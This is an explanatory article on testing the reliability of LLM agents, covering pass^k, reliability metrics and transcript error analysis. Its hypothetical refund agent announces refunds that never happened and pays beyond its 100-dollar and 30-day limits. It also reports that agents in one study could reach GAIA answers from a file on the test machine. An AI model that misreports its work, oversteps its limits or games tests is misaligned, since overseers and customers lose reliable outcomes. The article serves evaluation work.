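# How developers test the reliability of prompts and LLM agents

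## What developers test when they test a prompt or an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The input text is called the prompt. A handful of companies train such models and sell access to them. Far more developers build products on top of these models, and they usually leave the model as it is and write the instructions and software around it. They test that work by running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs, to learn whether the product will work as well for many customers as it did in the demonstration.

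Developers usually split the prompt into a system prompt, which holds their standing instructions, and a user message, which holds the current request. With only these, a model can produce only text, so it can write that it has sent an email but can't send one. To act, it needs tools. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes tool use as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The model emits a structured request, the tool call, and the developer's code (or, for some tools, the vendor's) carries it out and returns the result.

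An agent is a model running in a loop of such calls. A program called the harness, or scaffold by some writers, sends the model the conversation and the list of tools. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool or the loop hits a limit. The configuration is the harness plus everything else the developer sets, including the model version.

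### A shop's refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. It looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $100, and passes larger requests to staff. Its configuration has the same kinds of parts as those listed in Anthropic's *Define your agent*. That reference page covers a service where developers store agents, and every change to an agent creates a new numbered version.

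| Part | What the shop has set |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version from one vendor |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it answers); the vendor's default for randomness |
| System prompt | Look up the order first. Refund up to 100 dollars if the parcel arrived within the last 30 days. Pass larger refunds to a person. Never announce a refund that has not gone through. |
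| Tools | `look_up_order`; `issue_refund`, which creates a draft that a second call must confirm; `hand_to_person` |
| Context file | The shop's two-page refund policy, which the harness adds to every conversation |
| Skill | A folder of instructions on damaged parcels, which the model loads only when a case calls for it |
| Harness | The shop's own program: it runs the loop, retries a failed tool call once, drops the oldest messages when a conversation grows long, and stops after 15 steps |

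The refund tool accepts any amount. The 100-dollar limit appears only in the system prompt, so it holds only if the model follows it. A prudent shop would also enforce the limit in code, but this one hasn't, so it has to test whether the model follows it.

Now suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived broken. The model calls `look_up_order`, which shows a 64-dollar kettle delivered six days ago. It then calls `issue_refund` for 64 dollars, and the tool returns a draft number with a note that a second call must confirm the draft. The model writes a reply without making the second call. It apologizes, tells the customer that the shop has refunded her 64 dollars, and says the money should arrive within five working days. The reply is kind and gets the order, the amount and the policy right, but the shop's database contains no refund.

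Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the terms developers use to describe such a case. An eval is a test of an AI system, made up of an input, a run, and a rule for judging the result. A single test case is a task. Here the task consists of the customer's message, a database in which order 4471 exists without a refund, and the success criterion that the database ends up with exactly one refund of 64 dollars for that order. One attempt at the task is a trial. The transcript, or trace, is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

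The grader is the person, code or model that decides whether a trial passed, and the result can depend on what the grader checks. In the kettle case, someone who reads only the reply will pass the trial, but three lines of code that query the refunds table will fail it. Anthropic's sample refund task combines several graders. One checks that the refund went through, another that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a third that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) assesses whether the agent showed empathy. Only the first of these would have been certain to catch the missing kettle refund.

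### Model and harness together

Every trial of the refund agent tests the model and the shop's harness together. If the harness dropped the tool's note about the second call before the model received it, the refund would still be missing, and a better model would not help.

In one well-documented case of this kind, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained in March and April 2026 that it had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. It had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It had also shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had sat idle for an hour, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Finally, it had added a line to the system prompt that limited replies to 100 words and the text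 between tool calls to 25, which lowered two models' scores by 3% each on one of the broader evals Anthropic ran afterwards. These faults lay in a setting, the harness and the prompt, so developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline.

How much the harness matters in general is disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that it often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are of similar strength. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. By comparison, the six leading models in the standardized harness scored within 4.9 points of each other.

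Liu and Han (2026) object in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all such comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once, though ten runs of one unchanged setup have differed by as much as 6 points. They tested seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points.

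With particular models, the harnesses' scores did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks. The lower scores coincided with responses being cut off at the length limit, and OpenCode does not continue such responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, similarly found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex was consistently better across the four models run in both.

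Liu and Han's design is stronger because it includes reruns, which are needed to tell a harness effect from luck. Their averages count against any general rule that the harness matters more than the model, but they don't justify crediting a score to the model alone. A harness that suits one model can hurt another's performance, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen. Harness code can also become obsolete as models change. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how the company's engineers added resets to a harness to handle one model's behavior, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved that way and didn't need the resets.

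*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), the closest published study to the refund agent, measured how often four models complied with banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 93.6% of cases right when the harness included a reviewer and 82.1% when it could reach the policy only by searching for it. It ranked first among the four models in the first harness and last in the second. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. The test of whether harness effects differ between models fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so that result is tentative. It is still relevant to the shop, which has to decide whether to give the model the refund policy directly or let the model look it up.

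### Benchmarks, product evals and ordinary software tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing models or agents. The shop needs a product eval, which tests one product on its own tasks. In *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, illustrate the difference with an agent that cancels orders. Its product evals might check that it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, gives little information about either, because the benchmark has no access to the company's systems. Husain and Shankar would use benchmark scores to choose a promising model to start from, and product evals for everything after that.

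Some of the refund agent is ordinary software. The function that adds up an order's total always returns the same total for the same input, so one test showing that it correctly returns 64 dollars settles that input until someone edits the code. Developers test tools and harness code this way, and a grader that queries the refunds table is also ordinary code with a fixed answer. The agent as a whole, however, can pass the kettle task and fail it five minutes later with the same configuration.

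### Why the same request produces different runs

Part of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is what practitioners mean by sampling. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy support agent whose next token is one of four actions, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (Real models spell out an action in several tokens, but the logic carries over.)

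| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 1, then, about 36 in 100 conversations would start with something other than looking up the order, and about 2 would start with a refusal. A different token often means different wording in a chatbot, but in an agent it can mean a different tool call, with a different result that every later step builds on. Hydari and Iqbal therefore separate variation in wording, which may be harmless, from variation in action, which may cost money.

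Setting the temperature to zero does not make the output repeatable, though it is the obvious remedy. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software takes the most probable token each time. Some developers no longer have this option. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

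For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent a large open model the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

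The answers differ partly because computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. A server groups requests from many customers into batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. Many engineers instead blame parallel hardware, where the order might depend on which processor core finishes first. Horace He shows that this explanation is mostly wrong, because the computations a model uses to produce text give identical results when the whole workload is identical. When he rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size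 no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but a test job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 in the faster of his two versions.

Differences this small matter only when the model's choice is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several processors, batch sizes and models, and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that the refund agent is most affected in borderline cases, such as a parcel that arrived 30 days ago or a customer who wants 95 dollars back plus postage. In those cases the agent may be almost equally likely to refund or hand over, and someone else's request on the same server can change which it does.

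The remaining sources of variation lie outside the model. An order may pass the 30-day limit overnight, a payment service may time out, or the vendor may update the software that serves the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a repeated run against a live database is not the same experiment, and they advise developers to restore a saved copy of the data, or to replay recorded tool results, before each trial. The shop can return order 4471 to its unrefunded state and set the clock to the same morning every time. But it can't control sampling or the load on its vendor's servers, so it has to run the kettle task several times and count how many trials pass or, where even one failure is unacceptable, estimate pass^k, the probability that all of k trials succeed.

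## What reliability means and how it is measured

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For the refund agent, the period can be a number of requests. Suppose the agent handles 99% of requests correctly, its failures are independent, and the shop receives 200 requests a day. The chance of a day without a failure is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the agent handled 99.9% correctly, the chance would be 82%.

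In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that AI agents in general have none of these. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, users can ask it anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. The shop's problem is easier because it needs an answer for only one product. It can write down what counts as a failed refund, draw its tasks from real requests and freeze the configuration. The result then holds only for those conditions. In *AgentWorld* (2026), Agarwal, Das and colleagues at PayPal varied a simulated customer's personality and saw pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task, though they ran only 19 such simulations.

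Average success is the share of trials that pass. It doesn't show whether failures are limited to the same few requests or could happen on any of them. Capability is what an agent can do on its better attempts, so an agent can be capable of a refund it often gets wrong. Safety, in the narrow sense used by Rabanser and colleagues, concerns how much damage a failure does. The shop could tolerate an agent that needlessly hands 2% of easy refunds to staff, but not one that fails equally often by paying customers ten times what they are owed, which the shop's refund tool would allow.

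### Success at least once and success every time

To separate capability from reliability, developers set pass^k beside a metric with an almost identical name, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds rather than all of them. If a task has success probability p and the trials are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 to score programs written by the Codex model. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Developers compute either metric for each task and then average the results across tasks. Averaging the success rates first would hide the difference between an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, and an agent that solves every task half the time.

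| Agent | Success on each task | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip | 50% on all | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Both agents would score about 50% on one run through the tasks. Cubing that average would give both a pass^3 of 12.5%, which is wrong for the fixed agent.

On a stream of random requests, the two agents would fail equally often, so neither is better by the engineers' definition. But the shop can work around the fixed agent's failures by finding the half of requests it can't handle and sending those to staff. The agent then works every time on the rest. The shop can't do this with the coin-flip agent, because it could fail on any request.

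A falling score can also hide whether a model fails a few tasks every time or many tasks some of the time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that used to solve nine of the tasks on every attempt drops to a pass rate of 60%. It may now solve only six tasks, but on every attempt, or it may still solve nine, but none of them on all four attempts. Repeated runs of real agents show many tasks that are solved on only some attempts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model from Anthropic attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once and only 12 every time.

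### Estimating pass^k from a few trials

Nobody knows p, so developers have to estimate pass^k from n trials, of which c succeeded. The standard estimator is

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trials, taken from the n, that contain no failure. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

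Suppose the shop runs the kettle task ten times and eight trials pass. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate for k = 8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed pass rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8⁸, or 17%.

The results differ because the estimator samples trials without replacement. With two failures among ten trials, almost any group of eight includes at least one failure. The power formula treats 0.8 as the true success rate and assumes an unlimited number of trials at that rate. If the true rate is 0.8, 17% is the right answer, and the estimator's result looks far too low.

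But the estimator is right on average. With a true rate of 0.8, all ten trials pass in 11% of experiments, and the estimate is 100%. Nine pass in 27% of experiments (estimate 20%), eight in 30% (estimate 2.2%), and seven or fewer in the remaining 32% (estimate 0). Across all experiments, the estimates average 16.8%, exactly the true value. The power formula averages about 29% over the same experiments, because lucky runs raise it more than unlucky runs lower it.

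The estimator is unbiased, but with k this close to n, it is nearly useless for a single task because one trial can move it from 2.2% to 20% or to zero. The remedy is to choose a smaller k or run more trials. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language model, derives the worst-case error of the pass@k estimator and settles on at least two to four times as many trials as k. The same bound holds for pass^k, since all k trials succeed exactly when none of them fails. Ten trials therefore support a k of 2 to 5. At k = 3, the estimator gives 47% for the kettle task and the power formula gives 51%, a gap that matters much less.

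Published pass^k figures don't all use the same formula. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 trials at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds. They report a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, calculated with the power formula. The unbiased estimate is 8.7%, because n and k are both 20 and the model passed all 20 trials on only 44 tasks.

Both formulas assume independent trials of one task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases as the number of attempts. If the shop runs ten different refund requests once each, it has one trial of each of ten tasks, which doesn't show whether the kettle refund would work twice. Repeated trials also don't make up for a poor choice of tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the random variation between runs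 from the variation due to which tasks are in the set, and show that extra trials reduce only the variation between runs.

### When one success is enough

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agents, thinks developers should rarely use pass@k. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, he gives the example of a 20-sided die that passes when it shows a 20. Each roll has a 5% chance of passing, but the die's pass@100, the chance of at least one pass in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. He argues that some value of k, usually a fairly low one, will make anything look good. A user who needs ten attempts to get one good result concludes that the product is junk, and a job with several steps succeeds only if every step does.

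Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person in the loop. For example, a program might write ten versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. Pass@10 measures how often such a program will succeed. Anthropic likewise recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and also uses it to find faulty evaluations. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 trials, the most likely cause is a mistake in the task or its grader.

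The refund agent doesn't qualify, because a failed trial may already have sent money to the wrong person. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of software calls, makes the same point about any agent whose actions have side effects. Its results also show that pass@k can hide large differences in reliability. Nineteen models attempted 467 tasks five times each. Their pass@5 scores all fell between 85% and 92%, but their pass^5 scores ranged from 42% to 86%. The small model gpt-5.4-mini had a pass^5 score 26.3 points below its average success rate, while the gap for the strongest models was 1.8 to 3.8 points. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pass^3 scores were between a third and a half of pass@3 scores.

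### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

pass^k covers repetition under unchanged conditions, which is only part of what engineers ask of a reliable system. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making treat reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when nothing changes. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions do change. Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad the failures are. They turned these into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

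| Dimension | Metric | How they compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that passed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between two runs' action frequencies |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps one must edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and calls |
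| Robustness | Tool faults, environment, prompt wording (three metrics) | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, in groups of similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
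| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a broken rule |

If the refund agent passes the kettle task in all five runs, its outcome consistency on that task is 1. If it passes in four runs, the consistency is 0.36, and if it passes in three, it is 0.04.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used for predictability. The researchers combine compliance and harm into a safety score, 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm), but leave it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still score well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every metric separate and has testers set the minimum acceptable results before the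 runs. This also suits the shop better, since steady costs don't make up for a customer's missing refund.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the vendor allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with tool data in altered formats, and with faults injected into calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they had the model rate its own confidence from 0 to 100, and an LLM judge checked whether the model had broken any rules.

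### What the study found

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but its outcome consistency was only 0.83.

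Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of tokens and computing varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can vary more because it has more ways to solve a task. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

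The models handled tool faults better than reworded instructions. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. When instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, and it matters for a shop whose customers all write differently.

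The comparison overstates how well the models handle faults, though. In the study's published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before it passes an error to the agent. If run as printed, that code would let a fault through on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). High scores here don't show that an agent can cope with a payment service that fails all afternoon. The finding that the models are weak to rewording doesn't depend on these retries.

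The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They used only one harness per benchmark, and they ran the agents at temperature zero, which may make them look more consistent than they are at ordinary settings. After the first release, they had to correct the formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to every task whose five runs did not all have the same result, so four passes out of five scored the same as three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used the original formula to calculate the range of 30% to 75% reported in their announcement, *New Paper*. They also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from websites that hosted copies, and they blocked access to both.

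On November 25, 2026, the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still covered the same 15 models. The newest, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were released in April and May, so the dashboard does not show whether reliability still trails accuracy in later models.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that could predict its own failures could hand those cases to a person. How useful its stated confidence is for this depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination means that successes get higher ratings than failures.

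Suppose two versions of the refund agent each handle ten requests and get seven right. The flat version rates every request at 70%. Its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help the shop find the three failures. The sharp version rates the seven successes at 95% and the three failures at 30%. Its calibration is worse, at 0.88, because all the requests rated at 95% succeeded and none rated at 30% did. But the shop could catch every failure by sending requests rated below 50% to staff. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate successes from failures, is 0.79 for the flat version and 0.97 for the sharp one.

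Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved from a low level on τ-bench, but has stagnated or become worse on GAIA. On the τ-bench tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 for discrimination and GPT-5.2 scores 0.57, while random ratings would score 0.5. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks on which the model had low confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random.

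Other studies mostly find overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Their agents tended to be better at telling successes from failures before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, and were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long web searches, average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but the success rate was 31%.

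Models can also be underconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on CORE-Bench, a benchmark they had nearly mastered. The models passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. Developers therefore can't assume that models are always overconfident, and have to compare stated confidence with results on their own product's tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that confidence scores are useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities until someone has rescaled them against real outcomes.

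### Where the definitions give odd answers

An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. Real models with low accuracy can also score high on reliability measures. The weakest model on GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the model at the top of the reliability ranking. On the τ-bench tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.98. The robustness is high because a model that solves few tasks has little accuracy to lose when conditions get worse.

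Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that a gain in accuracy would not automatically count as a gain in reliability. But their formula for outcome consistency may account for some of their main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy. If an agent improves from 20% to 80% success on every task, its outcome consistency starts at 0.36, drops to zero at 50% success, and returns to 0.36. Meanwhile, its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. For the shop, which wants refunds to be right every time and doesn't benefit from an agent that fails consistently, pass^k is the better measure of consistency.

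Consistency in the path an agent takes is not always desirable. The refund agent might read the policy before looking up the order in one run and after it in the next, and no customer would notice. An agent with several routes to a solution may even cope better when one is blocked, and a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest leaving path consistency out of the score where variety is welcome. Fixed paths do make an agent easier to audit. Where a particular order matters, as it does when the refund must go through before the agent announces it, the shop can test for that rule directly instead of relying on a general score for path similarity, which would mix dangerous variation with harmless variation.

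### Whether enough capability makes these metrics redundant

One view is that reliability metrics measure a temporary lack of capability, so developers should wait for better models. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and a confidence score of 100% would be accurate for every answer.

Arithmetic partly supports this. For a given average success a, pass^k can't be lower than aᵏ (the coin-flip agent) or higher than a (the fixed agent). At an average of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, but at 99% it must be between 95% and 99%, so measuring it separately adds little. The results from *APIFlow-Bench* are consistent with this, since the strongest models lost so few points over five runs. On CORE-Bench, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

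Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when agents are nearly perfect, and that today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, they estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that they could be wrong, and that a linear extrapolation of their own data reaches full reliability in about three years. But they don't believe the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

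Measurements on business tasks support their view for now. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of 9 points. On pass^20, they scored 47.5% and 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average success but second on pass^20. A shop that compared these models only by average success would have missed most of the difference its customers would notice.

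The objection is sound for consistency as average success approaches 100%, but much weaker for robustness, predictability and safety. The models that passed 93% of runs on CORE-Bench were still poor at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. At that success rate, the refund agent would mishandle about 14 of its 200 daily requests, and its confidence would be a poor guide to which ones. High accuracy on tidy test messages also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on messages full of typos, or limit the size of a mistaken refund.

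If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of passing each trial on every task, it would have passed all 20 trials on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). It actually did so on 47.5%, which puts it much closer to the fixed agent than to the coin-flip agent. Most of its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which helps developers because they can examine those tasks for the cause.

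## Failure patterns and the test cases built from them

To find out what to fix in an agent, developers read transcripts, note what went wrong in each, and count the problems that recur, because a pass rate shows only how often the agent fails. Husain and Shankar call this error analysis, and in their guide on hamel.dev they rate it the most important activity in evaluation. On their own projects they have spent 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, and they advise putting most of that effort into understanding failures rather than building automated checks.

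### Reading transcripts and taking notes

Husain and Shankar start with about 100 transcripts covering different kinds of customers and requests. One person reads at least 30 of them and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong in each. This person should know the customers well and have the final say on quality, because several reviewers with equal authority tend to get stuck on disagreements.

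Husain and Shankar ask for the first failure in a transcript because early mistakes tend to cause later ones, so fixing it may fix the rest. The person reading the transcript describes the problem as a customer would experience it and leaves the cause for later. In Husain and Shankar's experience, this produces better notes and lets the reader cover more transcripts. The notes should include problems that the model didn't cause, such as a missing feature.

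The reader takes notes on the first 30 transcripts without help from a language model, because early suggestions can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would recognize. After that, a model can search the remaining transcripts for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. The reader then groups similar notes into failure modes and counts them. A model can propose groups, but the reader has to check them.

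### Ten transcripts from the refund agent

Suppose the shop's head of customer service reads ten transcripts, with the refunds table open beside them.

| No. | Customer's request | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle arrived broken, 64 dollars | Announced the refund but never confirmed the draft |
| 2 | Lamp in the wrong color, 38 dollars | No problem |
| 3 | Coat doesn't fit, 140 dollars | Paid it instead of passing it to a person |
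| 4 | Toaster is faulty; the customer has two recent orders | Refunded the other order |
| 5 | Headphones don't work, 45 dollars | Told her the money was on its way; no refund in the database |
| 6 | One of two mugs broke; a long chat about replacements follows | Refunded both mugs |
| 7 | Unwanted book, 20 dollars, delivered 41 days ago | Refunded it despite the 30-day limit |
| 8 | Has last week's refund reached my bank? | Can't look up payments, so told her to wait |
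| 9 | Vase arrived cracked, 72 dollars | The confirming call failed; announced the refund anyway |
| 10 | Scarf, 30 dollars, ordered 35 days ago, delivered 12 days ago | Took the order date for the delivery date, refused, then gave staff the wrong date |

She then groups the notes.

| Failure mode | Transcripts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a refund that hasn't gone through | 1, 5, 9 | 3 |
| Pays although the system prompt forbids it | 3, 7 | 2 |
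| Refunds the wrong order | 4 | 1 |
| Loses a detail from early in the conversation | 6 | 1 |
| Misreads a tool result | 10 | 1 |
| Can't see payments (missing feature) | 8 | 1 |
| No problem | 2 | 1 |

Transcript 10 contains three mistakes but counts once, under the misread date that led to the other two. Transcripts 7 and 10 both involve dates but need different fixes, because in transcript 7 the agent had the right date and paid anyway. A language model might well group them both as "date errors". Husain and Shankar warn about such groupings, giving the example of a model that files "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues.

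She looks for causes only after grouping the failures. The harness caused the mug failure by dropping the message in which the customer said that only one was broken. The coat failure calls for a limit in code more than a better prompt. Husain and Shankar advise fixing such obvious gaps straight away and saving expensive automated checks for failures that persist. The counts help to set priorities, but the shop should also consider how much damage each failure does. One refund to the wrong order may cost more than three missing refunds that customers will complain about.

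### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar's rule is to review at least 100 transcripts and to continue until further transcripts stop revealing new failure modes or changing existing ones. The ten transcripts above are far from that point, since four of the six failure modes appeared only once.

If a failure mode affects a share f of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts (100, for example) include at least one case is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Pass@k uses the same arithmetic.

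| Share of requests affected | Chance of seeing it in 30 | Chance of seeing it in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% |

A reader can therefore stop finding new problems and still have missed one that affects two of the shop's 200 customers every day. To find rarer failures, Husain and Shankar search transcripts that are likely to contain them, such as those with unusually long conversations, repeated retries or customer complaints. They also include some randomly chosen transcripts in every batch, because targeted searches favor problems that someone already knows about. The shop should estimate failure rates only from the randomly chosen transcripts, because a batch chosen for its complaints will make failures look more common than they are.

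### Patterns that developers look for

Some kinds of failure turn up in so many agents that a developer can look for them from the start.

| Pattern | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Ignored or conflicting instructions | The system prompt allows refunds for 30 days, the damaged-parcel skill says 60, and the agent follows one in some trials and the other in the rest |
| Wrong tool or wrong arguments | The agent calls `issue_refund` with the right amount and the wrong order number |
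| Claiming success without checking | The reply announces a refund that exists only as a draft |
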